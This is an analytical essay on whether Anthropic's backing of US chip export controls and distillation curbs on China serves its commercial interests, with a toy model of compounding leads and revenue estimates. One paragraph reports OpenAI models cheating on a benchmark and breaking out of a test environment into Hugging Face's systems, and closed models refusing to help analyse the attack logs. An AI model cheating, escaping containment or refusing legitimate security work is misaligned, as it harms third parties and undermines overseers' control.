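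The paper relies on three sets of figures for much of its case. Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at the lead of 12 to 24 months. It says only that such a lead "may be possible to lock in" if the government acts, and that the present lead is "at least several months". The range is a forecast by a company with a stake in the policy, and nobody can check it without knowing what went into it.

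The paper also says that under tighter restrictions the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, a figure it credits to "one study". This is probably IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which forecasts who will get the AI chips made in 2026. It counts chips in units of one B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. American companies make 6.89 million units and Chinese companies make 167,000. If no American chips reach China, the United States gets three-quarters of the American output, or 5.17 million units, and its partners get the rest. The United States then has 31 times China's supply. If smugglers take 4 percent of the American output to China, they add 276,000 units to China's supply and the ratio falls to 11.7, or to 11.2 if the smuggled chips come out of the American and allied shares.

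If this is the source, the ratio of 11 assumes that smuggling continues despite the ban. The crackdown on smuggling that Anthropic recommends would bring the ratio closer to 31, so Anthropic chose a modest number. But the forecast covers only one year's new chips, while China's total stock also includes chips it bought or smuggled earlier. IFP's later report on Hopper chips shows how much the ratio depends on assumptions. With no sales and no smuggling, the American advantage in chips made in 2026 is between 21 and 49 times, depending on how much developers can use a faster, less precise arithmetic that only the newer Blackwell chips support. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, but sales never reached that scale.

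Anthropic's figures for Huawei come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. Anthropic reports that Huawei "will produce" 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire, who wants the controls kept, gave these figures as the most Huawei could plausibly produce, based on it making 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. McGuire's middle case has Huawei making half as many chips and producing under 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, falling to 1 percent by 2027. So here too Anthropic used the figure less favourable to its argument, though it presented an upper limit as a prediction.

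The share falls even though Huawei's output doubles. McGuire assumes Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026 and about 10.1 million in 2027, so Huawei goes from making 30 percent as many chips as Nvidia to 40 percent. But the percentages imply that the average Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of the average Nvidia chip in 2026 and only a twentieth in 2027, as Nvidia moves to new designs and Chinese factories stay at 7 nanometres. McGuire used advertised performance and the roadmaps both companies had published by September 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei presented a new and ambitious roadmap at an engineering conference in 2026, so the forecast is already somewhat dated.

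Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out most of the ways Chinese developers get compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated their total in April 2026 at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese-made chips supplied about 900,000 of these, legal imports 460,000, smuggling 450,000, and chips rented in other countries about a million. Smuggling and overseas rental, the two channels Anthropic wants closed, therefore supplied more than half of the total. The rental estimate is the least certain of the four, and the November 2026 rule has since restricted some of that trade.

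### A toy model of the lead

A little arithmetic helps to show how these pieces fit together. The model below is only an illustration. It appears in none of the works discussed here, and its numbers are convenient guesses. Suppose that one number, C, measures the capability of a country's best AI, and that it grows at a rate k:

dC/dt = k × C, with k proportional to compute^0.3

With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the compute roughly doubles the pace of progress. If the leader has 11 times the follower's compute, it progresses about 2.05 times as fast (11^0.3). If the leader's rate is 1 a year, the follower's is therefore 1/2.05, or about 0.49.

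The leader and the follower both start with a capability of 1. After two years the leader has reached 7.4 and the follower about 2.7. The leader passed 2.7 about 12 months earlier, so the follower is 12 months behind, and the gap grows by roughly half a month every month. The lead can also be measured by how long the follower will need to reach 7.4, which is about 25 months because it improves more slowly than the leader did. Anthropic describes its hoped-for lead in both ways, saying that American models will be 12 to 24 months ahead and that China will match the models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030.

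The effect of AI-assisted research on the lead is less obvious than the argument suggests. Suppose that better models speed up research on both sides, and that the boost depends only on how good a country's models are. The follower still takes 2.05 times as long as the leader to reach any given level, so after two years it is still 12 months behind. With faster research, a 12-month gap means a larger difference in ability, which could matter a great deal in a cyberattack or a war. Automation lengthens the delay only if it makes research depend more on compute, as it would if chips replaced researchers. If that raised the exponent from 0.3 to 0.6, the follower would be 18 months behind after two years.

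So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader. Now let it also gain a fraction s of the capability gap each year by copying:

follower's growth = k₂ × C₂ + s × (C₁ − C₂)

Here 1 stands for the leader and 2 for the follower. As the gap widens there is more to copy, until copying makes up for the follower's slower research. From then on both grow at the leader's rate, and the ratio between them stays at

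C₁/C₂ = 1 + (k₁ − k₂)/s

With s = 0.5, the ratio settles at about 2.03. A leader growing at a rate of 1 a year takes 8.5 months to grow by that factor, so the follower is eventually 8.5 months behind. With s = 2, the delay is under 3 months. If the leader stopped and the follower did no research of its own, copying would close 39 percent of the gap in one year at s = 0.5 and 86 percent at s = 2.

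The table gives the follower's delay for three compute advantages. IFP forecasts an advantage of about 4 times if Nvidia sells China a cut-down Blackwell chip in moderate numbers, about 11 times with a leaky ban, and 31 times with a perfect one.

| Leader's compute advantage | No copying, after two years | Slow copying (s = 0.5), once settled | Fast copying (s = 2), once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
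| 4 times | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| 11 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 2.7 months |
| 31 times | 15 months | 10 months | 3.3 months |

### Why the labs also want action on distillation

When copying is fast, tighter chip controls achieve very little in this model. Stopping all smuggling, which raises the advantage from 11 times to 31, adds less than a month to the lead. Even if the controls completely stopped the follower's own research, the follower would stay less than five months behind. Slowing copying from s = 2 to s = 0.5 adds almost six months to the lead without changing either side's chips. But slowing copying achieves nothing if both sides have equal compute, because the follower can then keep up through its own research.

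This is roughly how Anthropic explains its own policy. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation lets China "partially evade chip bans" and could bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. The Decoder reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The 2028 paper calls for Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and for the government to help American labs share information about them.

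The two measures also support each other. A lab needs a certain amount of compute to distill a model effectively, as Anthropic points out, so chip controls may slow copying as well as research. The 2028 paper says that Chinese labs also use American models as research tools, which would speed up their own progress.

Laws against distillation would not stop the other ways in which ideas spread. Researchers publish papers, change employers and infer what is possible from a competitor's product. Ideas can also spread from Chinese labs to American ones. In his 2025 essay, Amodei expected labs in both countries to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements soon. In the toy model, a settled lead of 12 months with an 11-fold compute advantage requires s to be about 0.3, and a lead of 24 months requires about 0.08. Copying alone would then close only about a quarter of the gap in a year in the first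 case, and about a twelfth in the second. That is very slow for a field in which Amodei thought several companies could build a model like R1 within months of OpenAI's first.

### What the conclusion cannot do without

The argument works only if research depends fairly strongly on compute. If the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.3, an 11-fold advantage would put the follower only 5 months behind after two years, even if it copied nothing from the leader. None of Anthropic's three texts estimates the exponent. The 2025 essay explains why it should be above zero and gives a figure for the overall pace of algorithmic progress, but does not estimate how much of that pace a lab would lose with fewer chips.

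The argument also depends on China being unable to get the chips in some other way. In 2025 Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. This is fewer than the millions he worried about, but far more than the "few tens of thousands" he said the controls were never meant to stop.

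The argument also depends on timing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the 2028 paper on this point in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and over ten years or more that could outweigh the benefit of a temporary lead. Anthropic can treat this drawback as small only because it expects the decisive period to come within about two years. Ding complains that the date keeps moving, from 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's essay to 2028 in the paper. This is a little unfair, because in the paper 2028 is the year by which transformative AI will "have arrived", which is compatible with the earlier forecast.

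Ding's better objection is that armies may be slow to make use of a powerful model. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", but Ding found that armies took decades to integrate electricity, which changed communications and logistics more than weapons. If AI spreads through armies nearly that slowly, a follower 12 months behind in models might be at almost no military disadvantage. Ding allows that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but says little about how likely that is. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, also makes the case for strict controls depend on how near superintelligence is. It cited an apparent plateau in AI progress as a reason to doubt that superintelligence was near, but that assessment of progress is now out of date.

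Amodei has also given reasons for the controls that don't depend on leads compounding. In another essay from 2026, he lists them with transparency laws among the measures that "preserve optionality", meaning that they keep choices open for later. In his July statement, he says that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. This is consistent with the toy model, in which a follower with less compute never overtakes the leader, however fast it copies. But with fast copying the follower stays less than three months behind, and the 2028 paper describes Chinese models as "only a few months behind" in the future that Anthropic wants to avoid.

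## What the labs answer

Anthropic's fullest answer to the self-interest charge is a post that Amodei published on 27 July 2026, three days after much of the technology industry defended open-weight models. People had accused Anthropic of wanting those models banned, so most of the post is about models and only one paragraph is about chips. Some of his replies therefore do much less than others to answer the charge about export controls.

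### The letter Anthropic did not sign

The industry's defence was an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Willison writes in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that Microsoft coordinated the letter. The list soon grew to 77 organisations, and a later copy of the same text, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 by 3 August.

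The signatories compare open-weight models to the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. They argue that a university or small company can build on a published model without training its own or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that competition among many developers lowers costs, and that customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and avoid being locked into one supplier. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to compute, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

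They concede that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need equally capable models. They also argue that a country that relies on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They defend distillation as a normal technique, and would use targeted legal and commercial rules to address "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models."

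Shepard (2026) noticed that the signatories never mentioned China or Moonshot. They did not mention chip export controls either, so Anthropic's refusal to sign is not evidence about its motives on chips.

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and he endorsed the proposed remedy for distillation. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines.

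An incident from the same month supports the signatories on computer security. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, and it used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Both sides could be right about different dangers, because a company can often patch a software flaw within days, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast.

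### The denial of a ban

Amodei wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop the people he worries about, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He granted that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but said that this had never been his goal.

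The only public evidence against the denial is an anonymous source's claim to Axios that leading labs or their allies kept proposing a ban, and the source named no lab. Amodei's admission also gives the denial some support, since he told officials who were considering a ban that the measure, which would help his company's sales, would not make the country safer. That was fairly easy to say by then, though, because his two biggest closed-model competitors had signed the letter and Anthropic was under pressure to explain why it had not.

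The denial is also narrower than it sounds. Amodei ruled out a ban on open-weight models "as a category" and called them a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. But the strongest models are the most likely both to have dangerous capabilities and to take customers from Claude. Whether those models would be allowed would depend on the safety tests he proposes.

### Tests that would bind Anthropic too

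Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests before release. The tests would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it reliably does what its developers intend. Anthropic would have to submit its own models. In 2025, the company likewise told Fortune that Amodei's proposed transparency standard was for "AI developers (including Anthropic)", as Lichtenberg reported.

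He also spoke well of industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from startups and universities. This exemption would address most of Sacks's complaint that approvals favour big companies, because the startup with $10 million in the bank would not have to pay for a test unless it built a frontier model.

It does less for developers of open models, who cannot repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Amodei points to research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer, and says that testing should show whether the extra risk is real. Relying on tests is reasonable as long as they measure danger. A standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a model would be the disguised ban on open models that Sacks predicted.

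Chinese models are a harder case. Amodei says that testing has to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. If it does not, and Moonshot publishes its next model untested, American cloud companies might still be allowed to offer the model. The tests would then burden only the developers who comply, including Anthropic. If the cloud companies are not allowed to offer it, the rule bans the model from American business, and Anthropic gains. Amodei's own argument supports allowing it, which is worse for Anthropic, because he says that keeping American businesses away from such models does nothing about misuse.

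Amodei has since proposed stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that the whole industry should slow down, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, even if other companies did not. In November he outlined a law with five elements, including limits on how fast AI may improve itself. These rules would also bind Anthropic, and would apply regardless of whether a model's weights were open.

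### The "outrageous lie"

In a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the *Big Technology* podcast, Amodei brought up the claim that he thinks only he can build AI safely and "therefore wants to control the entire industry". He called it the most outrageous lie he had ever heard. Huang had made a similar claim in Paris the month before.

Amodei wants Anthropic to be ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until its competitors copy them, and writes that this "works better if you are the leading company". The strategy gives Anthropic a reason besides money to stay in front, though it is not a plan to control the industry, since the leader needs competitors to influence. A sincere belief in that reason could lead to the same lobbying as greed would.

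Critics now mostly object to the effects of Amodei's proposals rather than to his intentions. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks, wrote that the September essay made the case to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic" (quoted from the BBC in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's denial does not address this objection, because a company can come to dominate an industry without planning to.

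Amodei also cannot easily say that his motives are beside the point. In the same podcast, he said he left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic because he doubted the sincerity of other companies' leaders, and that safety work fails under people "whose motivations are not sincere".

### A position older than Kimi K3

Anthropic's support for chip controls predates the model that set off the argument in July 2026. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the controls are "not a way to duck the competition between the US and China". He said American companies would still have to build better models in the end, but the United States should not give the Chinese Communist Party technological advantages when it did not have to. He described DeepSeek's researchers as smart, curious people who wanted to make useful technology, and he did not consider them adversaries, but he objected to the government they answered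 to.

Amodei was arguing for export controls in January 2025, 18 months before Kimi K3 came out, so he did not invent his position in response to that model. He could still have had a commercial motive, since Anthropic was already selling closed models and DeepSeek had just released R1. He had also argued for stronger controls a few weeks earlier, but this consistency is not evidence that he acted on principle, because a steady commercial interest would produce it too.

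He wrote in a footnote to the essay that the goal was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the "immense benefits" of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. He did not explain how China would get those benefits without the chips to build the best models itself. It could use weaker Chinese models or buy access to American ones. If it bought access, export controls would turn China from a competitor into a customer for any American company willing to sell there.

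### The Chinese state as the target

Amodei's main fear, he wrote in July 2026, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers China the most capable threat, though not the only one. He has the same fear whether or not such a government publishes its models. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be "trained in secret" and given only to the People's Liberation Army for its drones and the Ministry of State Security for surveillance.

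This is Anthropic's strongest reply to the charge about chips. A secret military model takes no customers from Anthropic, so the argument would hold even if no Chinese company ever sold a model abroad. A shortage of chips might also affect such a model, which a ban on open weights would not. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, likewise called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Communist Party close the gap with the United States.

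An export control reduces the number of chips in China but does not determine who gets the remaining ones. A government that is short of chips can give its army first claim on them. Moonshot and DeepSeek, which need chips to serve customers, would then run short before a secret project did. Anthropic can reply that the army depends on those companies for models, methods and trained people. Its 2028 paper describes China's AI labs as under the "jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party. The reply is plausible, but it means that the policy can weaken the Chinese state only by also weakening Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

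### Why disclaiming a ban does not settle the matter

The biggest gap in the July post is that Amodei could give up the ban and still support chip controls, which could do more for Anthropic's sales. A ban would keep Chinese models out of American businesses, while a shortage of chips makes those models weaker, later or more expensive for customers everywhere, including in Europe and India. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says he wants to regulate the "chokepoints" that determine how powerful open models can become. A Fudan University analysis of his policy proposals concludes that they "overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests". The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* groups chip controls with restrictions on open models and complex safety rules as policies that happen to crush his competition.

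Amodei has himself linked chip access to competition. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there depended on "how many chips they can get access to". So he knew that the controls could decide whether a particular competitor kept up. In September 2026 he wrote that his proposed restrictions on China would slow it enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in discrediting him, quoted the line accurately.

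The commercial benefit to Anthropic depends on how large a lead he wants. The danger he described in July was that China would build more powerful models than the United States. Even a lead of a few months would prevent that, as long as it lasted. The September essay and the 2028 paper call for a larger lead, which the paper puts at 12 to 24 months. A business might well choose a Chinese model that is three months behind Claude and costs much less, but it would be more hesitant to choose one that is 18 months behind. Much of the commercial benefit would therefore come from the part of the lead beyond what the July argument requires.

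Amodei has a separate reason for wanting the longer lead. He now thinks American developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up, and a country two months ahead cannot slow down by a year without falling behind. In the September essay, he promised that coordination would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics can object that he wants to protect commercial advantage, but he stated that aim openly.

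The best answer to the charge is to admit that the controls hurt Anthropic's competitors but deny that this is their purpose. The same chip can train a chatbot or a model that steers drones, and a US licensing officer cannot see what happens inside a Chinese data centre. If the Chinese state can also take over a private company's chips or models when it wants them, no practical rule could let Moonshot buy chips while keeping them from the Chinese army. Any version of the policy that worked would then harm Moonshot, regardless of who proposed it or why.

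Amodei also argued against a ban that was under discussion in July and would have been a more direct form of protection than chip controls. The ban could have taken effect within weeks, while almost four years of chip controls had not prevented Kimi K3. His opposition is moderate evidence at best against the charge of self-interest. He may have expected the ban to fail anyway, or to anger customers who also use open models, and he still supported chip controls, which have the wider reach.

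This answer shows that someone with no money at stake could hold Anthropic's position on chips. It doesn't show that Anthropic would hold the position if it lost the company money, and its support for chip controls can't settle that as long as the controls help both security and the company's sales.

### Distillation and the labs' own product

A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic more directly than chip controls do. In the week before Amodei's post, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling an Anthropic model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

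Anthropic's interest here is open and obvious, like a film studio's interest in laws against piracy, so it is not a pretext. The company also has a practical reason to ask for help. It bans accounts it catches distilling its models, but according to PPC Land, Amodei admits it can often identify them only after much of the copying is done. He says no company can solve the problem alone.

The scope of any new law would show how far the security argument extends. Amodei's stated concern is industrial-scale copying backed by an authoritarian state, and a law limited to such operations would match it. Anthropic's terms of service go further because they bind every customer, American or Chinese. If Congress wrote that broader rule into law, the law would also protect Anthropic from a Paris startup that poses no security threat. Supporters of open models have a similar fear, telling Axios that treating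 distillation as theft could lead to restrictions even on independently developed models.

### How OpenAI explains its position

OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, but added their names over the following weekend. Days earlier, OpenAI, like Anthropic, had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company regards open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework, which it has not described in detail. "Advances in Chinese open-weight models are not an argument against openness," the spokesperson said. In OpenAI's view, they show that the United States needs a way to evaluate new models quickly and get the most powerful ones to the people who defend computer networks.

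OpenAI's leaders were friendly to the letter before the company signed it. On the day the letter appeared, chief executive Sam Altman said he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, according to 杨, in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. The day before, the company's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists, including Forlini (2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*), that "having more models is a good thing", though he did not directly oppose a ban.

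OpenAI can support the statement and still ask for safety tests without contradicting itself, because the signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", accept action against unlawful copying and oppose only premature restrictions. On this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same things, and Anthropic's stated objection is to a few sentences about safety. But until OpenAI describes its framework, nobody can tell which restrictions it would consider premature.

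Forlini suggests that OpenAI's business reason for opposing a ban may be fear that the government will decide which models a company can offer. OpenAI had worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after the administration effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. If she is right, a company that sells closed models can have a commercial reason to defend open ones. Self-interest could then explain OpenAI's signature as easily as Anthropic's refusal, so neither decision is strong evidence of motive.

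## Who gains and who loses when chips are kept from China

The accusers infer that Anthropic earns more with the chip controls than it would without them, but they have not said how much more. Anthropic's IPO prospectus, published in October and November 2026, contains most of the figures needed for a rough estimate. The controls could raise Anthropic's profits by weakening the Chinese competitors that hold down its prices and by leaving more chips for American buyers while chips are scarce. But Anthropic's politics have also brought it into conflict with a major supplier and with the government.

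### Kimi K3 as a competitor

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026 and undercut them on price. According to Axios, Sacks pointed out that it was the first Chinese model to take first place on Frontend Code Arena, the site that ran the blind coding tests. Moonshot charged $3 for a million tokens of input and $15 for a million of output, while Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for its top model. A lower price per token saves less money if the model needs more tokens to finish a job. *The Kimi K3 Moment* (Bochinski, 2026), one software developer's impression two days after the release, reports that the two models used nearly the same number of tokens and did equally good work when run side by side.

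K3 was expensive by Chinese standards. In China, Moonshot charged 100 yuan per million output tokens for K3, up from 27 yuan for its previous generation, according to 快科技's *Kimi上去了 Anthropic换锚了？* (2026). Rival Chinese models were also cheaper, at $4.40 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and about 87 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). 钛媒体's *Kimi K3 时刻*, an analysis by the investment researchers Dolphin Research, argues that a short-term shortage of compute left K3 with no advantage in speed or value for money.

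This looks like the effect that the self-interest charge requires, in which a shortage of chips forces a Chinese company to raise the price of a strong model. But K3's price could also reflect its size, since a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive to run on any chips, or Moonshot may have raised the price simply because customers will pay more for a better model.

Publishing the weights also limits the effect of a Chinese chip shortage on prices. Moonshot planned to release them on 27 July, after which an American cloud company could run K3 on its own Nvidia chips, which it can buy despite the export controls. The controls can make Moonshot's own service slow or expensive, but they cannot raise the price an American company charges for the same model. They can protect Anthropic from open-weight models in its home market only by delaying the next model or making it weaker.

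Export controls did not delay the successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3 for long. In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of model ability (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot might have moved faster with more chips, but any protection the controls gave Anthropic in 2026 was modest.

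### What customers did

American companies were already looking for cheaper models when K3 appeared. ChinaTechNews describes a shift from competing to use the most tokens to choosing the cheapest model that can finish a job. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, put the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doing all the work, and at $1,339 with Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 sharing it. Anthropic still gets paid in the second case, but only for part of the job.

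Some of the cheaper work goes to Chinese models. Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, built its first in-house model on K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In late June, before K3 came out, Chinese models already held several of the top places for usage on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many models and switch between them easily, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than a bank or hospital with a long contract does, so its rankings are weak evidence about American business as a whole.

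Anthropic's sales are a better guide to how much all this has hurt the company. They rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, when K3 was on sale for all but the first two weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that its net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September. Customers from a year earlier were therefore spending about nine times as much in total, even if some had given routine work to cheaper models.

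Anthropic's sales growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) blames unpopular versions of Anthropic's Opus model, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable, and strong competition from OpenAI, and he mentions a possible summer lull. If he is right, Anthropic's most damaging competitor that quarter was OpenAI, an American company that chip export controls do not restrict.

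Investors disagree about how exposed Anthropic is to open-weight models. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), written before K3, estimates that the company has 54 percent of the business market for AI coding. It argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching from a tool built into a company's software process lasts longer. Investors who spoke to Olson for *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic* (2026) expected Chinese models to make mid-level AI even cheaper, but thought Anthropic could do well by selling its best models to drug companies, militaries and finance firms.

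### A rough estimate of the gain

Suppose that without the controls, Chinese competition would force Anthropic to cut prices by 5 percent on 40 percent of its sales. If it sold the same amount as before, it would lose

0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2 percent of revenue

In the third quarter this would have been $339 million, or about $1.4 billion over a year at the same pace. The full amount would reduce profit, because serving the same customers would cost as much as before. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so the price cut would have increased the loss to $906 million.

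Both percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. The table shows the yearly loss at Anthropic's third-quarter pace for other combinations.

| Share of sales affected | Price cut of 1 percent | Price cut of 5 percent | Price cut of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $0.1 billion | $0.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 40 percent | $0.3 billion | $1.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
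| 60 percent | $0.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $8.1 billion |

A large cut is plausible because K3 cost 70 percent less than Anthropic's top model. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was also about 12 times what it had been a year before, so the same percentages could mean several times as much money a year later.

Anthropic gains less from lobbying for the controls than from the controls themselves, because they have bipartisan support in Congress and would probably exist in some form anyway. If its lobbying raises the chance of strict controls by ten percentage points, the expected benefit in the middle case is about $140 million a year, or 0.2 percent of revenue. That would be a very good return on a lobbying budget, but it is a small gain to weigh against the risk of antagonising a president.

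If the compounding-lead argument is right, the commercial stakes could be much larger. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if it fails to do this. In November it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, Rijo reports. A Chinese competitor short of chips at that point would fall further behind in the market for the same reason that China would fall behind militarily. So the closer Anthropic's security argument is to the truth, the more the company stands to earn from the controls, and a large financial interest cannot show that the argument is false.

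### More chips for American buyers

Anthropic did not have enough compute in 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that the company admitted underestimating its needs. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it says is significantly more expensive than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It attributes the quarter's loss mainly to this expense and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. If a slightly better supply of chips had lowered the short-term price by 5 percent, Anthropic would have saved $250 million in three months, not much less than the $339 million from the price estimate.

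Controls on China increase the supply of chips to American buyers only if factories and memory makers are already working at full capacity. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use closely related production lines and the same scarce kind of memory, so manufacturers can then use the capacity freed by a cancelled Chinese order to make chips for an American data centre. Anthropic gains, and Nvidia loses little because it sells the other chips instead. If there is spare capacity, Nvidia loses the sale and Anthropic gains nothing. The two companies' interests are therefore less directly opposed than their quarrel suggests, because the shortage that makes the controls valuable to Anthropic also limits Nvidia's losses.

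Sales to China have been too small to affect the supply much. In its best recent quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there under licence, less than half of what Anthropic alone spent on short-term compute. Unrestricted sales of Blackwell chips would affect the supply more, because Chinese developers would want the same chips as American developers and could presumably pay for a great many of them.

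Anthropic does not present the controls to investors as a benefit. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the risks related to China that Anthropic lists in its prospectus. Anthropic warns that chip export restrictions have already affected how global supply is allocated, and that further changes could affect the terms and price of compute. It also warns that distillation could help competitors sell similar products at lower cost, and that developers in less regulated countries could move faster. But lawyers have no reason to mention a policy's possible benefits in the part of a prospectus that lists risks, so the omission is not evidence that Anthropic expects no gain from the controls.

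By 2 November Anthropic had signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Some require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic has customers for the compute, and Mills points out that customers can reduce their use quickly. A price war would therefore hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt a company that could cut its costs as revenue fell.

### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

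In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's lobbying against chip sales to China would therefore, if it succeeded, reduce the income of a shareholder that also supplies much of its hardware. Nvidia could retaliate by serving other customers first while chips are scarce, but this would damage its own investment, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

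Anthropic also has suppliers other than Nvidia. Its commitments to Google's cloud alone come to about $121 billion, and Google designs its own chips. Anthropic is therefore freer to antagonize Nvidia than a smaller developer would be.

The stock market provided a brief test of how closely investors connect Nvidia and Anthropic. Nvidia's board removed Huang in November 2026 but quickly reinstated him after President Trump invited him to return. Olson reports that technology shares rose on the news but Anthropic's fell, a week after the company completed the largest flotation in history. She expects Huang's return to help open-weight models and perhaps to get more advanced chips to Chinese competitors. The fall fits the view that Anthropic makes money from strict controls, but it is weak evidence. New shares are often volatile, and Huang's friendship with the president could worry Anthropic's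 shareholders for many other reasons. Olson herself suggests that investors may have been choosing between chipmakers and software companies.

### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

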